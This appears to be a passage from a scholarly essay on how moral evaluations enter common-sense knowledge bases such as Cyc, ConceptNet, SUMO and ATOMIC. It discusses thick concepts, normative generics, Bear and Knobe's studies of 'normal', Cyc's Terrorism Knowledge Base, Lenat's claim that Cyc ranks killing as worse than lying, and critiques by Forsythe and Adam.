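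An inference engine is far outside the community. On McDowell's view, the definition of murder above is bound to get some cases wrong. If a dictator legalises a massacre, for example, it is lawful, but most people would still call it murder. "Victim" is even harder to define. If a shopkeeper shoots a man who is robbing her, the bullet harms him, but many people would refuse to call him the victim, so anyone filling in that entry has to decide who was in the wrong. If a knowledge base classified such cases as most people do, this would probably be because its contributors shared the relevant values. Their moral judgments would then be present in the list of cases, even if no assertion mentioned right or wrong.

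McDowell's argument does not refute every view that separates description from evaluation. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka proposed in 2009 that the descriptive part of a thick word's meaning is often incomplete. On their analysis, calling a distribution "just" means saying that it is good and that it has certain properties, as a distribution, that make any distribution with them good. The word's meaning does not specify which properties these are. One could similarly define "murder" as a killing that is wrong because of certain unspecified features. Such a word has separate descriptive and evaluative parts, as Hare wanted, but an outsider still cannot apply it. Someone building a knowledge base would have to fill in the missing features by deciding which killings are wrong.

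The philosopher Pekka Väyrynen, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, thinks that speakers convey the evaluation without its being part of what their words mean. Consider people who reject the sexual morality that goes with the word "chaste". They don't like to say "Isolde is chaste", but they are just as reluctant to say any of these:

- Isolde isn't chaste.
- Is Isolde chaste?
- If Isolde is chaste, so is Tristan.

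None of these sentences states that Isolde is chaste, yet the praise persists in all of them, as something the speaker takes for granted would. If the praise were part of the statement that she is chaste, it should disappear when the speaker denies, asks about or merely supposes that she is. Speakers can also set the evaluation aside, as when someone says that the carnival was fun but wasn't lewd, and that she hopes it will be lewd next year. Väyrynen concludes that the evaluation is normally "not at issue". Listeners pick it up because they know that people who use these words mostly share certain values.

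More philosophers hold that the evaluation is part of the meaning, and they have evidence too. "Making fun of him was cruel and not bad in any way" sounds like a contradiction. Willemsen and Reuter, in *Separability and the Effect of Valence. An Empirical Study of Thick Concepts*, tested how easily speakers can take the evaluation back, and found it harder with negative thick words than with positive ones. But according to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, experiments so far have tested only blunt denials of this kind, not indirect cases like the carnival. Still, the results count against the idea that the evaluation is an ordinary conversational hint, which a speaker can withdraw without awkwardness ("I have to work, but I'm still coming to the party").

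Väyrynen's view has an odd consequence for the many rules in knowledge bases that have an "if". One such rule is that if someone is a terrorist, he probably belongs to an organisation. On this view, the stored rule is purely descriptive and no condemnation follows from it. But when the system prints it in English, a reader will take it to imply that terrorists are bad, just as a listener hears praise of chastity in the sentence about Isolde and Tristan. The evaluation depends on the reader's knowledge of how people use the word, which the engine lacks.

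The choice among these accounts matters less for the engine than for a human reader, because the engine needs a rule linking `Murder` to `Wrong` under all of them. The accounts differ on whether a builder can fill in the `Murder` entries without making moral judgments.

### What a watch is for, and what a weapon is for

Some evaluations seem to follow from facts much more easily. In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre pointed out that if a watch keeps time very inaccurately and is too heavy to carry comfortably, it is a bad watch. This conclusion doesn't seem to need an extra moral premise. He explained that "watch" is a functional concept, meaning that we define a watch by what it is for, so anyone who understands what a watch is already knows roughly what makes one good or bad.

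MacIntyre also used Prior's example that from "he is a sea captain" it follows that he ought to do whatever a sea captain ought to do. On its own, this inference has the same form as the one about reverent undertakers, so its "oughts" are vacuous by Pigden's test. But MacIntyre's idea of a functional concept gives it some content. Someone who knows what a captain's job is also knows that a captain who sleeps through a storm is doing it badly.

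A builder could capture this reasoning in a single rule:

`∀x ∀k ∀f ((IsA(x, k) ∧ Purpose(k, f) ∧ DoesBadly(x, f)) → BadOfItsKind(x, k))`

In words, the rule says that if a thing belongs to a kind that has a purpose, and it serves that purpose badly, it is bad of its kind. The rule mentions badness, so the inference is consistent with Pigden's theorem, but one could reasonably regard the rule as a definition. Knowledge bases contain a lot of information about what things are for, including ConceptNet's *used for* links, so with this one rule an engine could start to judge corkscrews, umbrellas and hospitals. The links would need cleaning first, because people also use things for purposes they weren't made for, such as knives to open paint tins. In this sense a common-sense knowledge base could contain a great deal of evaluative knowledge.

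Now apply the rule to weapons, whose purpose is to injure or kill. Rifle R1 jams on every third shot, so it is a bad weapon. Rifle R2 never jams and is accurate at 800 metres. By the matching rule for "good", the engine derives:

`GoodOfItsKind(R2, Weapon)`

Suppose that Dana shoots her neighbour with R2. R2 is a good weapon, but it doesn't follow that this shot, or any other, is a good act, or that R2 is a good thing to have in the house. The accuracy that makes R2 a better weapon also makes Dana's attack more likely to kill. `GoodOfItsKind` relates an object to a kind and measures the object against that kind's purpose, whether or not the purpose is good. The British philosopher Peter Geach made a related point in 1956 when he argued that "good" works like "big", since a big flea is not a big animal.

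Judging whether a good weapon is put to good use requires a premise about when killing is justified, which can't be derived from the purpose of weapons. The same is true of roles. A good assassin leaves no witnesses, so an engine could derive that an assassin who left one did badly as an assassin, but few people would call this moral advice.

MacIntyre hoped to extend the argument to people. He said that in the tradition going back to Aristotle, "human being" is a functional concept, related to "good human being" much as "watch" is to "good watch". If so, facts about how someone lives could show that he is a bad human being, not just a bad captain. A builder could try to encode this by adding an entry that begins `Purpose(HumanBeing, ...)`. Watchmakers settle what watches are for, but there is no comparable way to settle what belongs in that entry. People who disagree about how to live would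 fill it in differently, so the entry would be a normative claim written as a fact about function.

### "Boys don't cry"

Most common-sense entries are generic statements, such as "tigers have stripes" and "people love their children." They describe a kind of thing without specifying how many members they cover. A few exceptions don't make them false, which suits a system that works with defaults.

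Some generics do not describe, or do more than describe. Leslie (2015) discusses "boys don't cry" in *Hillary Clinton is the Only Man in the Obama Administration*. If someone says this to a sobbing boy, his sobbing does not refute them, and neither would statistics showing that boys cry as much as girls. "Friends don't let friends drive drunk" became a slogan because friends do let each other drive drunk.

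Leslie argues that words like "boy", "friend" and "scientist" each have two senses. A scientist in the descriptive sense has a certain training and occupation, while a scientist in the normative sense lives up to the ideals of science. She draws on experiments published in 2013 by Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman. The researchers described a physics professor who spends her days writing equations but clings to a theory against all the evidence. Participants could accept that she is clearly a scientist in one sense but ultimately isn't one. They could say the reverse about a woman with no scientific training who revises all her beliefs in light of the evidence. "Bartender" and "bus driver" usually lack a normative sense.

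Leslie argues that a "true scientist" is not just a very good scientist. Good scientists are all scientists, but the normative sense of "scientist" can pick out an entirely different group of people. If the whole profession became corrupt, for example, someone could say that no true scientists were left in it and that the only one in town was a curious plumber.

*‘Boys Don’t Cry’ (2021)* disputes the double meaning. It argues that the normative reading comes from how speakers use the sentence in conversation, and that the conditions under which the sentence is true need not reflect that reading. Väyrynen treats "chaste" similarly.

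A knowledge base makes the problem practical. Suppose that a volunteer enters "boys don't cry", meaning that they shouldn't, and the software stores it as a default:

`∀x (Boy(x) → ¬Cries(x))`, unless something more specific overrides it

The engine will now predict that a boy who has just fallen off his bicycle isn't crying. The norm has become a false description that contains no recommendation, so a person reading it later cannot tell whether the volunteer was mistaken about boys or had views about how they should behave. Auditors can measure stereotypes in stored generics, but they cannot tell from that measurement alone what the contributors meant.

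### The average and the normal

A careful builder of a knowledge base might replace bare generics with "people normally do X", which sounds like a claim about frequency. In *Normality* (2017), Bear and Knobe tested whether people understand it that way.

For their first study they recruited 92 people online and asked about 20 topics, choosing topics where they expected the average to differ from the ideal. About a third of the participants guessed the average amount, for example how many hours of television a person watches in a day. Another third gave the ideal amount, and the rest gave a normal amount. No one answered more than one version of the question, so nobody was deliberately placing "normal" between two other answers. These are some of the mean answers:

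| Topic | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.03 |
| Servings of vegetables a month | 34.81 | 67.67 | 51.97 |
| Lies told a week | 24.25 | 2.75 | 8.43 |
| Percentage of students who cheat on an exam | 34.64 | 3.50 | 15.97 |
| Percentage of middle-school students bullied | 27.59 | 2.31 | 27.26 |
| Money cheated on taxes | 604.56 | 136.45 | 636.60 |

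The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 topics, while Bear and Knobe would have expected a third by chance. The distance between the normal amount and the average varied a lot. For lies, the normal amount was much closer to the ideal than to the average; for bullying, it was almost the same as the average; and for tax cheating, it was slightly higher than the average. When Bear and Knobe repeated the study with a larger sample, three of the six exceptions were exceptions again. They conclude that something besides the average and the ideal probably also affects what people consider normal.

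Their second study avoided the word "normal", in case the word itself had produced the effect. They asked 101 new participants whether particular amounts were large or small, and estimated the point at which an amount starts to count as large. For television, this point was 3.83 hours, a little below the guessed average of 4.00. Ideals had a much weaker effect than in the first study.

The third study used 542 participants and 48 short descriptions, six for each of eight categories such as dogs, salads and hospitals. Participants rated how average, how ideal or how good an example of its category each one was. The most average grandmother enjoyed baking and reading but was occasionally grumpy. Participants rated a sweeter one, who told stories and knitted in front of her grandchildren, as less average but a better example of a grandmother. Averageness ratings alone explained half of the variation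 in how typical the examples seemed, and adding ratings of how ideal they were raised this to 87 percent.

These three studies show only correlations. For the fourth, Bear and Knobe invented a hunting tool called a "stagnar" and showed 302 people 100 of them, for one second each. Each stagnar had a letter grade for how well it hunted. The experimenters varied both the average length and the ideal length, which earned an A. Participants then used a slider to make either a normal stagnar or an average one. Those who made a normal one were drawn towards the ideal length as well as the average. They had not simply misremembered the average, because participants who made an average one moved slightly away from the ideal. The effect was modest, as the two lengths together explained about 15 percent of the variation in the lengths people chose as normal.

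In a follow-up that asked whether stagnars were large or small, the ideal had no significant effect after 150 participants. Bear and Knobe then recruited more participants and found an effect. They reported that they had looked at the data before recruiting more, so this result deserves a bit less weight than the others.

The grades in this experiment measured how well a tool, such as the rifle, served its purpose, not whether hunting was right. So when "normal" shifts towards an ideal, that ideal can be moral, as it may be with lies, or merely practical.

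A knowledge-base entry such as "people normally do X" may therefore reflect partly what people do and partly what the contributor thinks they should do. If someone enters three hours as the normal amount of television, an engine that uses the number to predict behaviour will predict an hour less than similar people guess the average to be. (The true average could differ from both, as the study only measured beliefs.) Nobody can tell from the stored number how much of it reflects frequency and how much reflects approval. The entry is still a descriptive claim, so a program that treated it as a recommendation would be making a further mistake.

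People make this second mistake themselves, at least when they are young. Bear and Knobe cite research in which children heard that the members of a group always eat orange berries, and concluded that it would be wrong for a member to eat another kind. Adults do this much less, if at all. Someone who reads "people normally do X" might make the same mistake, and so might a programmer who has a robot correct every departure from a default.

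### Whether a definition can remove the evaluation

One could reply that terms in a formal language don't have to carry the evaluations that English words do. A builder can define "normally" as "in more than half of cases" and tell contributors to enter counts from a survey. She can define `Murder` as whatever a particular criminal code calls murder. If she worries that colleagues will read too much into the names, she can call the predicates `P417` and `P418`, since the engine works the same way whatever they are called.

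The history of statistics suggests that this can work. In *The Average Isn't Normal*, Cowles and Knobe (2022) argue that people ordinarily think of the normal in a value-laden way, so scientists' frequent use of a purely statistical average needs explaining. They look for an explanation in nineteenth-century changes to scientific practice. So people can learn to keep frequency apart from approval, though it doesn't seem to come naturally. Contributors who type whatever seems obvious to them have had no such training, and telling them the definition may not be enough.

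The reply is also more convincing for "normally" than for "terrorist". Little is lost if "normally" comes to mean "more than half the time". But if a builder defines terrorism as violence against civilians that aims to frighten a population for political ends, the definition covers some wartime bombing of cities by recognised governments. If she accepts this result, her predicate no longer matches the way many people use the English word. If she adds an exception for governments, declared wars or just causes, she has to decide which violence deserves the name. McDowell would expect her to keep facing this choice, however long the definition became. For words like this, she may not be able to write a predicate that is both neutral and consistent with ordinary usage.

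## Inspection: what the knowledge bases say about people, weapons and institutions

Cyc has terms for victims and terrorist groups, and some of the assertions its builders wrote with them are public. Most of the public ones were in OpenCyc and in ResearchCyc, the fuller version that Cycorp licensed to research groups. In *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc*, Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues counted 2.2 million assertions in the whole knowledge base and 306,000 in OpenCyc, about one in seven. By 2012 OpenCyc had grown to some two million assertions, most still about which things belong to which kinds.

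### People and events in Cyc

Most classification uses two predicates. `isa` puts an individual into a collection, and `genls` puts one collection inside a larger one. Other assertions restrict what a predicate can apply to. For example, `biologicalMother` relates an animal to a female animal, so the software rejects "Julia gave birth to a prime number" as ill-formed.

Matuszek and colleagues also printed samples from the fuller knowledge base. This one concerns victims:

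`(relationExistsAll victim Event Victim-UnfortunatePerson)`

In English, every person in the collection of victims was the victim in some event. The assertion doesn't require anyone else to have done anything, so someone struck by lightning could presumably qualify. When the shopkeeper shoots the robber, whoever enters the shooting into the knowledge base still has to decide whether to assign the robber the victim role.

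Two sample rules concern the people who make things happen. The first classifies an agent who causes a situation, in any sense of "causes", as a "causal actor" in it. The robber, the shopkeeper and perhaps the person who sold her the gun would all count, so the rule can't be about blame. The second rule uses motives only to predict what people will do. If a situation gives an agent a motive to play some role in a type of event, an event of that type becomes more likely. For example, a large inheritance makes it more likely that a nephew will poison his aunt, and a tax deduction makes it more likely that he will give to charity.

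The entry for social gatherings is harder to classify. Its comment excludes a group of people waiting for an elevator, because they are not expected to talk to each other. "Expected" could mean that they probably won't talk or that etiquette doesn't require it. Another assertion makes social gatherings disjoint from conflicts, so a wedding cannot be a conflict, although a brawl can be part of it. Perhaps the builders were describing what a party ought to be like, much as Bear and Knobe's participants did with grandmothers. But putting parties and fights in separate categories is also convenient.

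The samples contain some recommendations, but these are for the people entering data. One is a suggestion to record the date of any social gathering, which the paper glosses as "appropriate or desirable".

The longest example describes Martin Luther burning a papal bull. The encoding represents the event as a social gathering in Wittenberg on 10 December 1520, attended by Luther and at least forty university students. During the gathering, something Luther did caused a fire that destroyed one copy of the bull. The encoding distinguishes the copy from the text, so Cyc does not infer that the text no longer exists. Matuszek and colleagues mention that one could add the symbolic meaning of the act, using existing terms for rejection and the Roman Catholic Church. A Catholic and a Lutheran could both accept all of this, including the rejection.

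### Laws, customs and aims

Cyc's first notation gave each term a list of slots with values. It could record that George Bush considered Vladimir Putin a friend. According to *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006), it could not represent what people believe or desire, or a custom such as the rule in modern Western cultures that adults may generally have only one spouse at a time. CycL removed these limits.

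The rule about spouses is a clear report of a norm, restricted to certain cultures and a certain period. But Panton and colleagues give it only in English, so their paper does not show whether Cyc had a general predicate for permission, which would also cover parking and abortion, or just a special rule about marriage.

Cycorp's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the side of the road on which one should drive as an example of something that varies between legal contexts. To test whether its staff had taught Cyc the rules of the road, Cycorp says it would write down questions in advance, such as what colour a yield sign is and which way you should turn your wheels when you park facing uphill without a curb. So Cycorp wanted Cyc to answer at least some questions containing the word "should". The answers would be detached statements in Raz's sense, since they state what a particular country's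 traffic code requires.

Cycorp's *Technology Overview* has several rules about institutions. One is that if you own something, you own all its physical parts. Another is that public companies have an incentive to maximise profits for their shareholders. Some economists would call this a duty, but Cycorp presents it as a fact about how businesses behave. To show what ordinary logic can express, the overview gives the rule that if someone gets out of prison, they had earlier committed a crime and a court had then found them guilty of it. That is false of people the police hold and then release without trial, and of many political prisoners. Default rules can have exceptions, but this one seems to describe a justice system that is working as it should.

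CycL can also express that someone aims at something, believes it or dreads it, and can nest these attitudes. None of the samples in these papers and company documents contains a general predicate for moral obligation or moral value. This is only weak evidence that Cyc lacked one, because Cyc had nearly 15,000 predicates by 2006 and the samples include only a few dozen.

### The Terrorism Knowledge Base

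Cycorp's fullest record of people, weapons and organisations together was the Terrorism Knowledge Base, an extension of Cyc for intelligence analysts. It was meant to hold all relevant knowledge about terrorist groups: their members, leaders, sponsors, ideologies, finances, capabilities, intentions and tactics, with full descriptions of particular attacks. By 2005 it covered 2,249 terrorists and 810 terrorist organisations.

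Experts entered up to 100 facts an hour by filling in a form for each person or group, and the software recorded the source of every fact. Analysts could search by several criteria at once. A search for terrorist organisations founded in 1991 returned six. Adding Islam as the religion or ideology narrowed the results to Abu Sayyaf in the Philippines and Adolat in Uzbekistan.

An invented group G might have entries like these:

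`TerroristGroup(G)`
`CanUse(G, CarBomb)`
`Intends(G, OverthrowGovernment)`
`Believes(G, Justified(ArmedStruggle))`

The word "justified" appears in the last line, but only as part of what G believes. An analyst can use that belief to predict whether G will accept a ceasefire. Nothing in the four lines implies that a car bomb would be wrong.

The first line is the doubtful one, for the reasons given in the last section. When a name was not yet in the knowledge base, the software searched the web for descriptions and turned them into a type. Cycorp's staff illustrated this with two phrases about Abu Sayyaf, "a Filipino terrorist group" and "Filipino militant group". Journalists often choose carefully between "terrorist" and "militant", so their choice could determine how Cyc classified a group.

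The software also collected facts automatically. It checked each one against the knowledge base for contradictions, then searched the web again for the complete statement. These checks were fairly weak. In a test on 24 famous people, the software would have wrongly stored 37 of 137 distinct claims. It also once found that Germany sells its soul, because it had treated "soul" as a type of product. The checks would not necessarily stop a moral opinion from a web page either. But the software only looked for information that fit a field in its forms, such as founders and dates, and the forms don't seem to have had a field for moral verdicts.

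### SUMO, ConceptNet and ATOMIC

The clearest vocabulary for obligation is in a different project. SUMO, the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology, is a free collection of definitions and rules in formal logic, which Ian Niles and Adam Pease first described in 2001. It has three basic deontic attributes, *obligation*, *permission* and *prohibition*, and treats laws and promises as kinds of obligation. A user attaches an attribute to a whole statement. Searle's example would look roughly like this:

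`(modalAttribute (pays Jones Smith FiveDollars) Obligation)`

Other rules connect the attributes. For instance, something is obligatory exactly when its opposite is not permitted. As in standard deontic logic, a user still has to supply the first obligation.

SUMO's documentation defines an obligation as something that *some authority* requires an agent to make true. On this definition, the line about Jones means only that some authority requires him to pay. But the line has no place for the authority's name, so a reader could easily take it to mean that Jones ought to pay, whether or not any authority requires it. A careful builder would always use another SUMO predicate, `confersNorm`, to record who or what imposed the norm.

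ConceptNet has no deontic relation. Its relations for wants include *desires*, *causes desire* and *motivated by goal*, so it can record that a person wants respect or that hunger makes people want to eat. Volunteers can still enter moral opinions through the relation *has property*, which they can use for "murder is wrong" as well as "ice is cold". ConceptNet stores both statements in the same format and has no microtheories to mark the first as somebody's view.

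One of ATOMIC's nine relations covers how others would see the person who acts. Someone who pays a compliment might be seen as caring, and someone who fights off an attacker as brave. Many of these words are thick concepts, and in most cases the crowd workers who wrote them were probably evaluating the person as well as describing them. But the relation is about how the person would appear to others, so an engine that reads "brave" as a fact about the person turns a report of a likely impression into an evaluation. ATOMIC has about 877,000 entries on 24,000 events, so a careless import could make this mistake on a large scale.

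### Four questions about a pistol and a murder

A visitor to Austin asks a system that draws on these knowledge bases whether a pistol is a weapon. One line of CycL would be enough:

`(genls Pistol Weapon)`

ConceptNet includes WordNet, a dictionary-like database in which a pistol is a firearm, a firearm is a gun and a gun is a weapon. An inference engine can therefore conclude that a pistol is a weapon just by following these links.

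She then asks whether murder is illegal here. If the builder defined murder as an unlawful killing, the answer is yes by definition, and the engine doesn't need to know anything about Texas. Otherwise it needs one assertion about the law and one about where she is:

`ist(TexasLaw, ∀a (Murder(a) → Forbidden(a)))`
`LocatedIn(Visitor, Texas)`

Cycorp's example of traffic rules in separate legal contexts works this way. SUMO's *law* attribute could also express the first line. A ConceptNet link from "murder" to "crime" would be less useful because it doesn't specify a jurisdiction.

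Do people think murder is wrong? This takes a statement about belief:

`∀x (Person(x) → Believes(x, Wrong(Murder)))`, by default

It has the same structure as one of Cycorp's examples, that Casey believes Lara had coffee with breakfast. ATOMIC could supply indirect evidence. If crowd workers described a person who kills someone as "evil", they probably thought that killing is usually wrong, or at least that other people think so.

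Finally she asks, "What should I do?" No published assertion from any of the four projects answers this, and no single assertion could, because she hasn't described her situation. Suppose she adds that she has a pistol in her bag and is about to enter a courthouse. An engine could then infer that the pistol can kill, that the law forbids her to carry it inside and that most people would disapprove. It could also relay advice. According to Cycorp, Cyc can keep two experts' rules of thumb in separate microtheories and report that one would advise X and the other Y, with each expert's reasons, but the visitor would still have to choose between them.

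The question about parking uphill seems easier because a learner driver who asks it either accepts the traffic code or wants to pass the test. The visitor hasn't said which rules she accepts. To give her plain advice, the system needs either a premise that she ought to obey the law or a goal someone has given it, such as keeping her out of jail.

### How to store "killing is worse than lying"

Lenat's remark about HAL doesn't specify how his team had entered the sentence. One possibility is a report of what people believe:

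`∀x (Person(x) → Believes(x, WorseThan(Killing, Lying)))`, by default

A survey could check whether people consider killing worse than lying. Knowing that they do would help an engine predict that people will lie to a gunman about where their children are, and that juries will treat murder more severely than perjury. It would not have helped HAL's crew much, because HAL could have predicted that they would rather hear a lie than die and still have killed them.

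Another possibility is to store the ranking itself, without mentioning anyone's beliefs:

`WorseThan(Killing, Lying)`

This relates two types of act. To compare particular acts, the engine needs a rule such as:

`∀a ∀b ((Killing(a) ∧ Lie(b)) → Worse(a, b))`

Taken strictly, this implies that swatting a moth is worse than lying in court to send an innocent man to prison. A builder can limit the rule to killing people and allow exceptions for cases such as self-defence. Panton and colleagues describe five truth values that a CycL assertion can have: true without exception, true by default, unknown, false by default and false without exception. A strict pacifist might mark the rule as true without exception and most other people might mark it as true by default, so even choosing a truth value involves a moral judgment.

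The ranking doesn't imply that lying is wrong, just as ranking silver below gold doesn't imply that silver is bad. It also gives no quantities, so an engine cannot use it to compare one killing with a thousand lies, or a certain lie with a one-in-a-million risk of causing a death. A household robot would face comparisons like the last one far more often than a straight choice between killing and lying.

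To affect what a machine does, the ranking needs a program that uses it. If A is again the set of available actions, the program might contain this instruction:

`choose an a in A such that there is no b in A for which KB ⊢ Worse(a, b)`

The symbol ⊢ means "allows one to derive", so the program may not choose an action if the engine can derive that it is worse than another available action. If HAL can only kill the crew or lie to them, the engine derives that killing is worse, and the program lies. If the ranking in the knowledge base were reversed, the program would kill them. This combination of a ranking and an instruction comes closest to what Lenat seems to have had in mind.

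If HAL has a third option, telling the crew the truth about the mission, the program still rejects the killing but may choose to lie, because nothing in the knowledge base ranks lying below honesty. Somebody has to add that ranking too, and decide how honesty compares with obeying orders.

A programmer could also leave the ranking out of the knowledge base and build the preference directly into the program. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* does something similar in s(CASP), a logic programming system that works backwards from a question to the facts that would support an answer. The paper represents an obligation as a constraint that excludes every outcome violating it. In its example, a housing community forbids dogs, but also requires a warning sign if there is a dog. If the facts include a dog, the program accepts only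 outcomes with a sign, and otherwise it accepts only outcomes with no dog. This gives sensible results for people who have already broken one rule and need to know what to do next. But once the dog is there, the program has no record that anyone broke the rule against dogs, so it can guide a choice without containing any statement that the owner did wrong.

### True within a viewpoint

In Cyc, an assertion also needs a microtheory. The ranking could go into one for the crew's morality, and a different ranking into one for a duellist who considers a lie dishonourable but a fair duel acceptable:

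`ist(CrewMorality, WorseThan(Killing, Lying))`
`ist(DuellistsCode, WorseThan(Lying, KillingInADuel))`

These don't contradict each other, even if `CrewMorality` contains a rule that killing in a duel is still killing. In the crew's microtheory, an engine can derive that a particular killing was worse than a particular lie, and in the duellist's it can derive the reverse if the killing was in a duel. In the general real-world context it can derive neither, though it can still report what each party thinks.

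The ranking's context also determines how widely it applies, because Cyc's contexts inherit assertions from more general ones. In Lenat and Marcus's example, the context for Canadian professional hockey is a special case of the contexts for Canadian sports, hockey, the period since 1900 and the real world. A ranking placed in the real-world context would apply in the hockey context and thousands of others, unless a more specific assertion overrode it.

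A footnote in their paper is relevant to which of these Cycorp would have chosen. They write that a context for somebody's beliefs generally contains beliefs that are false in a broader context, since otherwise there would be no need to create it. Under this policy, a belief that Cycorp's staff shared with nearly everyone would go into a broad context, without "people think" in front of it. If the staff treated morality the same way, they probably entered "killing is worse than lying" in the form of a normative claim.

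Cycorp's method for choosing what to enter points in the other direction. Its staff read random pieces of text and looked for what the writer had assumed readers knew. From a sentence about a horse going into a barn while its head was still wet, they extracted the fact that horses have heads and barns don't. A sentence about a woman who lies to a gunman, and whose neighbours thank her afterwards, also assumes some knowledge, but to follow it a reader needs to know only how the neighbours rank lying and killing, which is a report of their views.

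None of the assertions in these papers and company documents confirms Lenat's claim. Matuszek and colleagues printed fewer than a hundred of Cyc's 2.2 million assertions, and chose them from areas that had needed special care or revision, so the absence of the ranking from their paper is very weak evidence against the claim. Its absence from OpenCyc wouldn't be much stronger evidence, because OpenCyc left out most of Cyc's rules. Lenat was in a good position to know, and entering the sentence would have taken a minute. Cycorp says that every assertion in Cyc can be traced to a source, a context and a time, so its staff could presumably check the claim with a single query.

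### The "explicitly ethical" requirement

The closest thing to the HAL remark in Lenat's later work is the ethical requirement in his 2023 paper with Marcus. They write that an AI should keep people's confidences, with exceptions such as when a life is in danger or a court issues a subpoena. The first exception ranks saving a life above keeping a secret. However, it is part of a specification for future systems, and they do not report finding such an assertion in Cyc.

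Lenat and Marcus want the core principles to "appear inviolate", but they also give cases where these principles conflict. People lie to spare someone's feelings, and a doctor causes pain by snapping a dislocated shoulder back into place. Lenat and Marcus want the system to resolve such conflicts by reasoning about its own principles. General contexts would hold the broadest principles, and more specific contexts would inherit and revise them. A hospital context, for example, could inherit a rule against causing pain and add an exception for treatment.

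Lenat and Marcus hold that very few principles should never change. One of these, which they put in a small fixed "contract" between an AI and its users, is that everyone the system affects should know its current ethics and be able to inspect them. The paper never returns to this requirement, so readers don't learn which principles, if any, Cyc had in 2023.

The 2025 paper on s(CASP) reviews the same requirements and says that without access to Cyc it is hard to verify whether the system is explicitly ethical. It adds that this lack of transparency seems to rule out the kind of contract that Lenat and Marcus describe. Its summary table still rates Cyc as having "partially accomplished" the requirement, which is hard to reconcile with not being able to check.

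The table gives s(CASP) full marks because users can easily add constraints. The paper cites a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief and a system that automates administrative decisions. These applications show that a user can add restrictions and that others can read them. But a hospital could just as easily add a constraint that gives uninsured patients less pain relief, and s(CASP) would enforce it equally well.

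Cyc was still proprietary in 2025, but even a full release of its common-sense contents might not show what a given Cyc application counts as right. Cycorp keeps each client's confidential knowledge in separate microtheories that only some applications can use, and says that an application without access to them would probably reach its answers by very different arguments. One application it describes searches prescription data for opioid fraud and identifies "bad doctors". Lenat and Marcus's requirement would let a doctor it flagged read the principles behind that label, which she would currently have to request from Cycorp or its client.

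## Fieldwork and audits: values that enter through selection and wording

A knowledge base can be slanted even if every assertion in it is true. For example, one might contain forty true assertions about tenants and forty about landlords. Those about tenants cover unpaid rent, noise and broken windows, while those about landlords cover repair bills, taxes and the cost of an empty flat. Although it contains no assertion that landlords deserve more sympathy, a program that used it to explain a quarrel over rent would have far more material for the landlord's side.

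Researchers can learn how such a slant arises by watching the builders or studying what they publish about their work, but they have to count to find out how large it is.

### The builders at work

In *Studying Those Who Study Us*, a collection published posthumously in 2001, the anthropologist Diana Forsythe asked what the designers of expert systems assume about users and about knowledge. She observed and interviewed "knowledge engineers" at several academic laboratories. Roy explains in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, a short student paper on her work, that the engineers were usually graduate students who sat face to face with an expert and turned the expert's reasoning into formal rules.

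The engineers thought it was more or less obvious what knowledge is. They assumed that experts have it, novices lack it, and it applies in every culture. They relied on interviews alone, whereas an anthropologist would also watch the expert at work, because what people say they do often differs from what they do. Most projects also used a single expert and treated that person's knowledge as representative of the whole field.

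Suppose the single expert is a doctor who suspects that patients exaggerate their pain. She may never mention this in an interview but still dictate a rule that patients should wait for a scan before they get strong painkillers. Another doctor might have dictated the opposite rule. The engineer records her rule as medical knowledge, and her suspicion then affects everyone who uses the system, although no rule mentions it.

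Forsythe also worked on a system for teaching patients about migraine. *Using ethnography to build a working system* (Forsythe, 1992) reports that the first year of fieldwork produced extensive data on what people with migraine wanted to know, which called some of the project's design assumptions into question. A knowledge base that covered migraine drugs thoroughly but left out how to explain a week's absence to an employer would reflect somebody's view of what matters to a person with migraine, even if every statement in it were true.

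Fieldwork of this kind can show how a rule got into a system and what the builders took for granted, both of which are hard to learn from the finished system. It cannot establish how many rules are slanted, or in which direction. The engineers Forsythe studied built narrow systems at universities, so her findings apply to Cyc only by analogy.

Roy thinks she put too much of the blame on the engineers' beliefs. People who have to write everything as rules will come to think of knowledge as rules. Other AI researchers had also openly discussed how any way of representing knowledge leaves things out. If Roy is right, hiring a more varied staff would help only partly, because the format would still exclude whatever didn't fit.

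### Whose common sense Cyc records

Alison Adam, a British scholar of computing, made the best-known criticism of this kind against Cyc. She read what Cyc's builders had published, mainly a 1990 book by Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha, and asked whose knowledge the system was supposed to hold. According to Lenat and Guha, it was the knowledge everyone shares, including professors, waitresses and six-year-olds.

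Adam and Furnival (2010; first published 1995) pointed out in *Designing Intersections-Designing Subjectivity* that Cyc nevertheless sorted claims into two ranks. It tagged minority opinions as beliefs, while untagged entries counted as knowledge and belonged to `TheWorldAsTheBuildersOfCycBelieveItToBe`.

One untagged entry was that in America in the mid or late twentieth century, you are unlikely to get a speeding ticket if you drive less than five miles an hour over the limit. In *Artificial Knowing Otherwise*, Keyes and Creel (2022) recount Adam's objection, from her 1998 book *Artificial Knowing*, that a driver's gender, age, race and type of car may all affect the chance of a ticket, so the entry looks uncontroversial only from the builders' perspective.

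Suppose that a minority makes up a tenth of all drivers, and that police ticket 60 percent of them at that speed but only 1 percent of other drivers. Overall, about 7 percent of drivers get a ticket, so the entry is true of drivers in general but badly wrong for the minority. A more specific rule could override this default, but builders whom the police never stop may not notice that it is needed.

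Adam and Furnival worried more about entries on how people *ought* to be, such as claims about how people of different races should behave or what rights people with disabilities should have, which Cyc could present as common knowledge. They gave no example of such an entry in Cyc, and they thought Cyc's builders could equally well design it to expose unfairness. A later critique, *Constructing Common Sense*, argues that background assumptions do particular harm when they are invisible to a system's builders, its users and the people it stereotypes.

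Presenting common sense as shared by everyone also hides disagreement. Adam and Furnival mention the American lawyer Sharon Prost, whose former husband won custody of their two children in 1994 on the grounds that she worked too hard. The case challenged the common assumption that children are almost always better off with their mother. A knowledge base that recorded only this assumption would omit the arguments that were changing people's minds about it.

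Lenat and Guha had a partial defence. They wrote that communities that share beliefs easily spread rumours, prejudice and superstition, which is a good reason to record who believes what. A context named after the builders' beliefs also makes clear whose beliefs they are.

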